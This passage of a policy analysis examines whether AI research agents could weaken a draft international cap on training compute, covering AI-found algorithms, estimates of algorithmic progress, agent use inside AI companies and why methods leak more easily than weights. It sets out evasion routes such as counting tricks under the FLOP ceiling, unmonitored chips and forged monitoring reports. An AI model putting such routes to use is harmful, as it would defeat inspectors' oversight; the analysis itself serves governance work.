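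A smaller test could be quicker. Training three models with each recipe at every size in the table would take about 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP. Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed could finish that in 12 days, and no run would reach the reporting threshold. Extending the test with six runs of 10^22 FLOP each would take another 108 days on the same chips, and the draft agreement would require a report and written approval for each of these runs.

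## New algorithms in mathematics and computer science

Research in mathematics and theoretical computer science rarely involves training models, unlike a search for training recipes, so an inference-only facility could host the entire process. Models have already solved famous problems this way, although few of the solutions would make AI training cheaper.

### Cap sets

FunSearch, a system built by Romera-Paredes and colleagues, produced the first well-known result of this kind in 2023. It searched for large cap sets, which are collections of grid points with no three in a line. Each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and lines wrap around at the edges. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has 4 of the 9 points. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the largest cap set anyone had found contained 496. FunSearch found one with 512. Any two points determine the third point on their line,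 so a computer can verify the result in a fraction of a second by checking all 130,816 pairs.

The researchers noticed a symmetry they had not known about in one of FunSearch's programs for a related construction. They used it to narrow later searches, which raised the best lower bound on the growth of cap sets in n dimensions from about 2.2180^n to 2.2202^n. This bound matters to mathematicians but does not affect the cost of training.

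### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

Matrix multiplication is central to training AI models. The standard method for two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when the entries are matrices, so applying it twice takes 49 multiplications (7 × 7) for two 4×4 matrices.

In 2022 AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's method, published in May 2025, takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Methods with 46 had existed since 1970, but they assume that a × b equals b × a. This fails when a and b are matrices, so those methods can't be applied recursively to larger matrices split into blocks, as Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's can. Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet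 and Sedoglavic rewrote the 48-multiplication method without complex numbers, which made it usable for real matrices.

AlphaEvolve found the 48 products by evolving a program that starts with random coefficients and adjusts them to reduce the error, using the kind of optimiser that developers use to train neural networks. This isn't training, because no model's weights change, but an inspector who saw only the pattern of arithmetic might mistake it for training.

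### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

The 3-SAT problem asks whether any choice of true and false values meets a list of conditions, each involving three variables. For example:

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and (not b or not c or not d)

Making a and c true and b false satisfies all three conditions. With n variables there are 2^n combinations, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems, the best earlier algorithm took about 1.307^n steps. For 100 variables, that is roughly 4 × 10^11 steps instead of the 10^30 needed to try every combination, but each extra variable still multiplied the time by 1.307.

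In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which states that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps. The earlier record corresponds to a c of 0.386. A stronger version, SETH, states that the time needed gets arbitrarily close to 2^n as each condition includes more variables.

In October 2026, AI models refuted both. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any c > 0 it takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. The algorithm also counts the solutions. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found its core on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Staff then worked with Claude on the presentation. A model at OpenAI independently found a similar algorithm, which the company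 announced on 26 October. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

If the Claude model has 100 billion active weights, as in the worked budget above, writing 14 million tokens takes about 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed could do this in two hours. This estimate leaves out the text the model read and any failed attempts, which can use most of the compute. OpenAI had released solutions to 372 major open problems earlier that month. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) puts the success rate of OpenAI's AI at under 10 per cent, so it must have worked on more than 3,700 problems.

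People simplified the result quickly. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow points to proofs that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted within days. Both proofs use simpler arguments but give slower algorithms. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another simplification.

Fortnow explains that the algorithm doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithms still take about 2^n steps for n cities. Researchers can translate that problem into 3-SAT, but the translation uses far more than n variables. If 50 cities became a formula with 2,500 variables, for instance, a faster 3-SAT algorithm could still take longer than solving the original problem directly.

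### Asymptotic gains and constant factors

Theorists usually compare algorithms asymptotically, by how the number of steps grows as the input gets larger. This ignores constant factors. An algorithm that takes 1,000,000 × n steps is asymptotically better than one that takes n^2, but it is slower whenever n is less than a million.

For 3-SAT the crossover is beyond any possible computer. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from OpenAI's own parameters when its algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The version with the best bound tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. (Szeider did not analyse Anthropic's algorithm.)

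Better constants alone would not make the method practical. OpenAI's bound is, apart from a less important factor,

2^(K × n × log log n / √(log n))

where K is a constant. Even if K were 1, and with logarithms to base 2, this would beat the earlier record only above about 2^560 variables. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. The programs that engineers use for such problems rely on conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). They guess some values and, when these lead to a contradiction, record a new condition that rules out the same mistake elsewhere. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat CDCL.

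Matrix multiplication has a similar gap between theory and practice. Theorists describe a method by its exponent ω, meaning that the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n^ω. The last column of the table gives n^ω for n = 4,096.

| Method | Exponent | n^ω at n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 6.9 × 10^10 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 1.4 × 10^10 |
| AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications, 2025 | 2.792 | 1.2 × 10^10 |
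| Best exponent before OpenAI's work | 2.371 | 3.7 × 10^8 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1.3 × 10^8 |

The first three figures are actual counts of multiplications, while the last two leave out huge constants. AlphaEvolve's method did not improve the best exponent, then about 2.371, but a programmer could write it out and run it.

OpenAI's proof that 2.25 is achievable did not construct an algorithm. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructed one by packing several multiplications of polynomials into fewer. He encodes neighbouring polynomials as differences, so that most terms cancel when he adds up the results. This leaves a gap in the output where part of another product fits. In this way c multiplications yield c + 2 results, though with slightly longer inputs. Repeating the trick across many variables brings the exponent as close as desired to

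(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, below the earlier record. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 2.25 as c grows. But Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", a term for methods whose constants are too large for any real input. If the constant were only a million times that of the standard method, the matrices would have to be 100 million wide before the new method took fewer operations. At two bytes per number, one such matrix would fill the memory of 250,000 H100s.

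In November 2026 OpenAI also proved that no matrix multiplication method can have an exponent below 2.25. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found this even more surprising than the value itself, because he had expected proving any lower bound above 2 to be about as hard as proving P ≠ NP. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n × n matrices. For matrices 4,096 wide, the minimum is 67 million, about a thousandth of what the standard method uses. The theorem therefore allows large practical savings but doesn't provide a method that achieves them.

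### Why fewer multiplications may not save time

To multiply two 2×2 matrices, the standard method takes 8 multiplications and 4 additions, while Strassen's method takes 7 multiplications and 18 additions. Both operations count as FLOP, so Strassen's method raises the total from 12 to 25 when the entries are plain numbers. It lowers the total only when the entries are large blocks, because multiplying two blocks takes far more arithmetic than adding them.

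Even then, a chip may lose more time moving data than it saves on arithmetic. In the tiling example above, the arithmetic for two matrices 4,096 wide took about 0.14 milliseconds. Using Strassen's method once, on blocks 2,048 wide, removes an eighth of the multiplication work and saves 0.017 milliseconds. If each of the 18 block additions reads two blocks from main memory and writes one back, they move 453 megabytes, which takes 0.057 milliseconds. Strassen's method is then about 30 per cent slower than ordinary multiplication. The two would take equal time for matrices about 13,500 wide, or for smaller ones if a programmer fused the additions with the multiplications.

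Accuracy is another difficulty. Strassen-type methods add and subtract blocks before multiplying them, which tends to increase rounding errors, and training already uses number formats with few digits. A further difficulty is that AI chips have circuits built for the standard pattern of multiplying and adding.

A limit on FLOP could nevertheless make such methods attractive. Two levels of Strassen cut the multiplication work on large matrices by 23 per cent, and AlphaEvolve's method cuts it by 25. If nearly all of a training run consisted of such multiplications, a developer could do up to a third more training without exceeding the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. A developer with plenty of approved chips might accept a slower run to get that extra training. Inspectors could close this loophole by counting every matrix multiplication as if it used the standard method. Someone with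 only 16 unmonitored chips would gain nothing unless the method also saved time.

### Theoretical results that could matter for AI

A theoretical result is most likely to make training cheaper if it applies to an operation that takes up much of the work, helps at the sizes developers use, and suits the chips. Attention, which FlashAttention computes, is a plausible target. The standard method compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work.

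In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved that, if SETH is true, no algorithm can closely approximate attention in much less than quadratic time for inputs with large enough entries. SETH has since been refuted, so their proof no longer rules out a much faster method, but the refutation doesn't provide one. Fortnow notes that although ETH and SETH have both failed, other problems whose hardness results depended on them may still be as hard as people thought.

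A faster attention method would help most with long texts. In a transformer that represents each token by d numbers, each layer performs about 24d^2 operations per token with its weights and, on average, 2dn operations per token comparing tokens in a text n tokens long. With d at 8,192, the comparisons make up about 8 per cent of the arithmetic for texts of 8,192 tokens and 57 per cent for texts of 131,072. Even eliminating the comparison arithmetic would therefore save little in ordinary pre-training on short texts, but it could more than halve the arithmetic needed to train on very long ones.

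Some results could weaken an agreement without reducing the arithmetic required. For example, a training algorithm that needed much less communication would undermine proposals to slow the connections between chips, even if it used slightly more FLOP.

Cryptography is a more immediate concern. Inspectors might rely on digital signatures to confirm that a monitoring report came from a particular chip, and companies use encryption to protect model weights. Aaronson is virtually certain, from several sources, that AI companies have unpublished results that threaten some cryptography now in use, though he is much less sure what those results are. If one of the results broke the signature scheme that inspectors used, a facility could forge its reports while running prohibited training.

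## From single finds to the pace of AI progress

Most of the finds described so far are small on their own. The changes that Karpathy's agent found made training 11 per cent faster, and AlphaEvolve's better kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The growth of A depends on how many such gains researchers make in a year and on how well the gains combine.

Independent gains multiply, so gains of 10 and 20 per cent would make 32 per cent together, but real gains overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes tests of several well-known improvements, separately and together. Multiplying the separate results predicted a model 21.7 times as efficient as an older LSTM network, but the combined changes made it only 7.9 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, the combined gain was a third smaller than predicted. If agents' finds overlapped as much, tripling A would take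 about 16 gains of 11 per cent instead of ten or eleven.

Gains also level off when agents can improve only part of the process, just as a faster kernel can save no more than the kernel's share of the running time. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect agents to help most where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, and less with new architectures. They therefore expect "growth spurts", in which A rises quickly until the part that agents improve less limits further growth.

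### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Nobody can observe A directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated it in 2024 by fitting their statistical model to hundreds of language models of different dates. The growth rates of effective weights and effective data add up to that of effective compute. In terms of doubling times,

1/T(compute) = 1/T(weights) + 1/T(data)

If better methods doubled both the effective number of weights and the effective amount of data every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight months. The estimated doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This estimate covers models up to 2023, before reasoning models and research agents, so it is now a historical baseline.

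The main difficulty is separating the effect of better methods from that of more compute, because newer models were usually bigger too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce Ho and colleagues' estimate of the total gain, a factor of about 22,000, by roughly a factor of ten.

Newer estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5× to 60× per year. Cunningham and colleagues list several. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, adds one for models of fixed size trained on fixed data. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate.

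| What the estimate covers | Growth of A in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training at small scale | 1.5× | 3.4× |
| Better algorithms, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | 4.1× |
| Pre-training at frontier scale | 2.5× | 16× |
| Pre-training, Ho and colleagues, rounded to an eight-month doubling | 2.8× | 23× |
| All methods, lower estimate | 3.5× | 43× |
| All methods, higher estimate | 10× | 1,000× |
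| Least compute needed to match an existing model's score | About 60× | About 190,000× |

These figures differ partly because they measure different things. The estimate of 1.6 leaves out better training data, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests might account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. The tenfold figure comes from the same source, which presents it as a possibility and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

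Data matters for an inference-only facility because a model can filter text or write practice problems without changing its weights. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pre-training text gives a one-time boost, while producing post-training material may be easier to automate and expand.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each score on a general benchmark index, it fits a line through the models that set a new low for training compute. Such models can benefit from distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. One reply argues that the 60-fold estimate is too high for several reasons, but that threefold is too low because estimates based on pre-training ignore distillation and post-training. A catch-up rate is much more informative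 about how little compute someone would need to rebuild an existing capability than about progress beyond the best existing model.

Several well-known estimates are close together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a halving time of about eight months for training compute from Epoch AI, a guess of about fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of threefold a year from price data. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because a training-compute trend, an insider's guess and a price trend may not measure the same thing.

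### What the pace does to a limit in FLOP

If A doubles every T months, a run of C FLOP after t months has an effective compute of

E = C × 2^(t/T)

If T is eight months, there are 4.5 doublings in three years, so a 10^24 FLOP run at the end of that period is equivalent to a run about 23 times as large at the start. The table repeats the calculation for half and double that pace. The last column shows how long the draft agreement's 16 unmonitored H100s would need to match a 10^24 FLOP run from the base year, starting from the drafters' figure of two years.

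| Pace | A doubles every | Effective compute of a 10^24 FLOP run after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 16 months | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5 months |
| 2024 estimate | 8 months | 2.3 × 10^25 | 32 days |
| Double | 4 months | 5.1 × 10^26 | 34 hours |

Doubling the pace squares the multiplier, so a moderate speedup by research agents could matter a lot. But the pace was uncertain even before agents contributed to it. The ends of Ho and colleagues' interval give multipliers of about 6 and 256 over three years.

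The ceiling has a large effect even if A keeps growing. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If A also grows 2.8-fold a year, effective compute grows almost twelvefold a year, or about 1,560-fold in three years. If C is frozen, effective compute grows only 23-fold in those three years.

### Gains that depend on scale

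All these multipliers are calculated as if A were the same at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and his co-authors tested this assumption by training LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and comparing the compute each needed to reach the same error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes a larger training run. But most newer refinements to the transformer saved about the same share of compute at every size they tried.

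A claim that about 90 per cent of past algorithmic progress depended on scale most likely goes back to this study, where the figure is 88 per cent. It comes from a reconstruction of progress between 2012 and 2023, at a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP:

| Change | Compute saved | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
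| Changes that work equally well at any scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360× | 100% |

The 88 per cent is therefore a share of the gains that the researchers could reconstruct. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000. If the missing gains all came from improvements that work at any scale, such as better data, the scale-dependent share would be about 72 per cent. The transformer figure is also extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million weights. An LSTM with better settings might have narrowed the gap with the transformer. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the reconstructed gains when the researchers varied the difference in scaling by 25 per cent either way.

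Scale dependence gives a treaty little protection against methods people already have. The reconstruction applies at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, just above the draft's reporting threshold, so nearly all of the measured gain from transformers is available to someone training without approval. Scale dependence offers more protection against future methods, if their benefits appear only above the ceiling.

It also means that past rates of progress partly reflected the growth of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, because the design's advantage over LSTMs increases with size, but it doesn't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Under a ceiling, this kind of growth would stop once runs reached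 it.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100, and raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more. But they also offer another explanation for the historical pattern. Developers expected their computers to keep growing, so they looked for methods that would pay off on larger ones, and had little reason to look for methods that work well on small ones. A treaty would give them that reason. If this explanation is right, the past lack of progress at small scale is a poor guide to what people could find there.

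### Whether research needs more experiments

A limit on training restricts both the final models and the experiments researchers use to find and check new methods. Automated researchers could very quickly increase the amount of thinking that goes into AI research, while the compute for experiments stayed the same. People disagree about how much progress would result.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the question as a production function, an equation for how inputs turn into output:

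growth of A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

K is the compute available for research, and L is cognitive labour, by people or AI systems. θ is a constant. φ describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find as A rises, and λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. F combines the two inputs into a single amount of research effort:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

γ is the weight given to compute. The dispute is about σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose that γ is one half, that K and L both start at 1, and that L then rises a hundredfold while K stays the same.

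| σ | Research effort, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35× |
| 1 | 10× |
| 0.5 | 2× |
| Close to 0 | 1× |

If σ is above 1, extra labour keeps helping, because more thought lets researchers choose better experiments, design them more carefully and learn more from small ones. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a limit however many researchers there are, because their ideas still have to be tested. In that case, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, would require φ above 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because if φ were above 1, a fixed human workforce would be enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

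Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the firms bought far more of it per researcher. On a simple reading, compute readily replaces labour, with σ at 2.58. But larger models need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu also tried a version that replaces compute with the number of experiments a firm can run near the size of its best models. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In this version, more researchers without more large experiments would add almost nothing.

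The data don't show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, and the headcounts include sales and office staff. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute in most cases, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. That makes the ratio of research to training compute nine to one instead of one to three. A constant error would not change the estimates of σ, but a ratio that shifted over the years would. The second version is especially sensitive to such shifts, because a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

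Other models also leave this question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) omits limits on both training and experimental compute, so it can't show whether those limits would prevent an intelligence explosion.

For an agreement, the answer depends on how well small experiments predict large runs. The drafters estimate that 16 unmonitored H100s could run about 50 experiments of 10^22 FLOP a year, but only one of 10^24 FLOP every two years. If researchers could predict results from experiments a thousandth of the size, the same chips could run about 500 useful experiments a year for a 10^24 FLOP run. Compute is a tighter bottleneck for scale-dependent methods, because small experiments predict their results poorly. InnovationEval showed that compute was not always what held agents back in mid-2026, but better agents would reach this limit sooner.

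### Agents inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how far coding agents speed up the company's own research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results:

| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated tasks of two to four human hours, completed without help | 23% | 46% |
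| Delegated tasks of four to eight human hours, completed without help | 13% | 35% |

In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Each day, agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher, eleven times as much as before. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* shows how quickly this spending has grown recently.

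At the rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $2,400 would pay for 40 H100s running all day. List prices include the developer's profit, so the real number is probably smaller. Even so, 16 unmonitored chips might be too few to support a single researcher at this level, and a group that wanted hundreds of such researchers would need the large facilities where an agreement permits inference.

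The success rates are harder to translate into progress. They cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, the mix of tasks changed during the year, and researchers may have become better at picking suitable ones. Performance also varied widely between tasks. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed on 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference systems. If the tasks that agents fail delay all the other work, doubling the success rate on other tasks makes research much less than twice as fast.

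OpenAI's staff gave mixed accounts of the agents' contribution. According to The Rundown AI, they criticised the agents' research judgement and, for the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they had sampled, gave the credit to people. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pre-training. The claim about Codex is more relevant to A than any of the percentages, because it suggests agents have begun to contribute to methods as well as routine work. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team for three months of access to the best agents.

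Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, though Claude produced some of the ratings behind this figure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR's estimate comes closest to measuring the pace itself, and if A had sped up by the same factor, the bottom row of the threshold table would be nearly right. But METR measured benchmark scores, which also reflect physical compute, and it had no control group.

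### A cap on training with inference left free

In an uncapped company, better methods produce better models, which then help find better methods. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of this loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. For progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, their condition is

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to A > 1

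Cunningham and colleagues put the first term at about 1 and the third at 6.5, so for the loop to sustain progress, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold boost after a rise of some 16 points, which works out at 9 per cent per point, and they probably overstated the boost. On these figures the loop amplifies progress but does not sustain it. A find that raises A by 1 per cent would eventually raise it by about 2.3 per cent in total. Cunningham and colleagues add that the response has been getting stronger.

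A ceiling on training interrupts the loop, because a better method no longer leads directly to a better research agent. Suppose the best model permitted for use took 10^26 FLOP to train. A new model trained at the draft's ceiling would get a hundredth of that compute, so it could match the old one only after A had grown a hundredfold. That would take 4.4 years at the 2024 pace, 2.2 years at double that pace, and almost nine years at half of it. Until then, the agents would improve mainly through better software around them and the smaller amounts of post-training that the draft allows.

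Distillation, in which permitted models produce training text for new ones, could shorten the wait. At the catch-up rate of 60-fold a year, a hundredfold saving in compute would take about 14 months. The result would reproduce an existing capability with less compute. That would matter a great deal to someone with few chips, but it would not by itself produce a better AI researcher than those that already exist.

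The number of agents could grow immediately, unlike their quality. Chips that had been training models could run research agents instead, and faster kernels would let each chip run more of them. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, research labor (L) would rise steeply while experimental compute (K) fell to whatever the agreement still allowed. No AI company has worked under those conditions. OpenAI's agents have a lot of experimental compute and are upgraded to a stronger model every few months, so their record probably overstates what the same agents would achieve under a cap.

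Some differences work in the other direction. Leading companies gain little from a recipe that helps only below 10^24 FLOP, and their best people and agents spend little time looking for one. After a treaty, that would be the most valuable kind of recipe to find. The small-scale rates of 1.5 to 1.6 times a year are probably the closest historical match for capped training, and they would multiply A by only three or four in three years. However, researchers achieved them before they had capable agents, and mostly while aiming at larger models.

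## Why a discovery is harder to contain than model weights

A training recipe that works well below the training ceiling would be most valuable to people outside the monitored facilities, so the managers of an agreement might try to keep such discoveries inside. They can already realistically do this with model weights, because a facility never has to send those to its customers. But a new training method consists of text and code, which an inference facility exists to send out, so a customer who asks a research agent for a better optimiser receives it in the answer.

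### Size and bandwidth

Model weights are easier to protect than a discovery mainly because they are so much bigger. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. A method and its code might take up 100 kilobytes. The table shows how long each would take to send out over a slow connection. For comparison, it includes a pre-training dataset of 8 trillion tokens, at about four bytes per token, and the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The size of that source code comes from Jenkins (2026), *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*.

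| | Size | At 1 kilobit per second | At 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | 32 terabytes | 8,100 years | 1 year |
| Trillion-weight model | 1 terabyte | 250 years | 12 days |
| Source code of Claude Code | 59.8 megabytes | 5.5 days | 1 minute |
| A method with its code | 100 kilobytes | 13 minutes | 0.1 seconds |

The model is ten million times the size of the method, so a limit on transfer speed that makes the weights take a year to copy delays the method by about three seconds. Even compressed to a sixteenth of their size, the weights would still take 16 years to transfer over the slowest link.

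Slowing the link further would not help, because 1 kilobit per second is only about 30 tokens per second, roughly the speed of one chatbot conversation. A facility with millions of customers has to send far more.

AI companies already use the large size of model weights to help protect them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, which accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, describes limits on outgoing traffic from the systems that hold the company's weights. These limits make a large transfer stand out, so security systems can block it. The 1 megabyte per second in the table is a cap from the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to AI Futures' *AI 2040*, which is a July 2026 proposal for a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. The cap would apply to facilities that train new models, to protect the weights. The plan favours open research and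 expects almost all algorithms to become public immediately.

### Memory, rediscovery and recall

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares in detail the problems of protecting model weights and protecting methods. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its methods are in code, documents, messages and the memories of staff. The RAND researchers think that isolating the methods completely may be impossible. They also found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend. For example, the transformer is one of the most valuable ideas in AI, yet an expert can explain it in a conversation.

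An engineer can easily remember which optimiser worked and roughly why, but nobody can memorise a trillion model weights. Failures are just as easy to remember. A search may take thousands of test runs to find that an approach doesn't work, and one sentence reporting that result is enough to save someone else from repeating them.

Others can also make the same discovery independently, as two companies' models did with 3-SAT. Rediscovery is easier once people know that a result is possible, and it should be even more common when many customers can use the same research agents. If a search costs a few thousand dollars on a widely available model, keeping the result secret does little more than make competitors spend the same amount to find it. A commercial release gives competitors further clues. Longpre, a researcher at MIT, told Fast Company that he thinks competitors will inevitably try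 to extract and copy the best elements of every new model.

An agreement could order a company to delete weights it had never released, but it could not make people forget a method. The source code in the table shows how little a recall achieves. On 31 March 2026, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported that the company had accidentally published around 500,000 lines of it. The release contained no weights, but it did include the techniques by which Claude Code directs the model's work. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from the code-sharing site GitHub. By then a programmer had used AI tools to rewrite the code in other programming languages, and that version stayed online. (Published weights are just as hard to recall,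 so this difference applies only to weights that have stayed private.)

A leak of weights is worse in one respect, because whoever gets them can use the model immediately. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, just enough to hold the trillion-weight model in the table. A method is useful only to someone with the compute, data and skill to apply it, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, although someone without these could pass it on to a group that has them. However, a method can improve every model its new owner trains from then on.

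### Progress that does not travel well

*AI 2040* distinguishes improvements that spread easily, such as new architectures and optimisers, from those that are much harder to pass on. Its examples of the second kind are huge libraries of training environments, software and hardware designed for each other, and methods that depend on scale. A training environment is a set of automatically scored tasks on which a model practises during reinforcement learning.

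A library of environments takes a lot of work to build and may be too large to copy easily. A hardware-specific design may be easy to copy but useless without the right chips. A scale-dependent method can be as short to describe as any other, and large companies can readily copy it from one another, but a group with 16 chips can't do training runs large enough to benefit from it.

The first obstacle may not last. *Trust me bro just one more RL scale up*, an essay on the value of such environments, suggests that AIs may soon be able to build them. The instructions for building a library of them are far smaller than the library itself, and an inference-only facility could do much of the building. The same applies to training data, since a rule for filtering text can fit on a page even when the filtered text fills many disks.

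The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* also estimates what percentage of algorithmic progress would leak from facilities that develop new models. The last column below applies these percentages to the logarithm of A's growth, assuming A grows 23-fold inside the facilities over three years, as it would at the 2024 pace.

| Arrangement | Share of progress that leaks | Growth of A outside in three years |
|---|---|---|
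| Nearly all research is public | 67% | 8× |
| Researchers work inside a secure area but can leave | 47% | 4× |
| Researchers can neither leave nor send information out | 14% | 1.5× |

The drafters call these very rough guesses and say they are not security experts. Still, the first row implies that they expect a third of progress not to spread even when nobody is trying to hide it. That share would probably be smaller for discoveries from an inference-only facility. Agents there can't do the large training runs that reveal scale-dependent methods, so most of what they find would be code, recipes and proofs.

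The kinds of discovery described earlier differ considerably in how easily they spread. Training recipes have two rows in the table because copying an optimiser is very different from copying a dataset.

| Find | What someone has to copy | What the recipient needs | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | A few files of code | The same type of chip | High between owners of the same chip, otherwise low |
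| Recipe: architecture or optimiser | A short description or program | Compute for training, and some tuning | High, unless the benefit depends on scale |
| Recipe: data or environments | Terabytes, or instructions for recreating them | Storage, or a lot of inference | Low at present |
| New algorithm | A proof or program | Nothing specific | Very high |

A kernel tuned for the H100 would be immediately useful to someone with 16 unmonitored H100s. Owners of other chips could still use the idea behind it, such as FlashAttention's way of moving less data.

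Settings such as the learning rate take very little data to record, but they often suit only one model and dataset, as the Amharic tests of OPAL showed. New algorithms are the easiest to transfer. A proof in Lean lets the recipient check the result without trusting the sender, whereas checking a training recipe requires more training. But few new algorithms reduce the compute needed for training, so they are often the least relevant to an agreement. Optimisers and architectures are the main concern, because they are easy to copy and can raise A directly.

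### How fast methods have spread

Three recent cases have reasonably clear dates.

| Method | First appearance | Use elsewhere | Published by its developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
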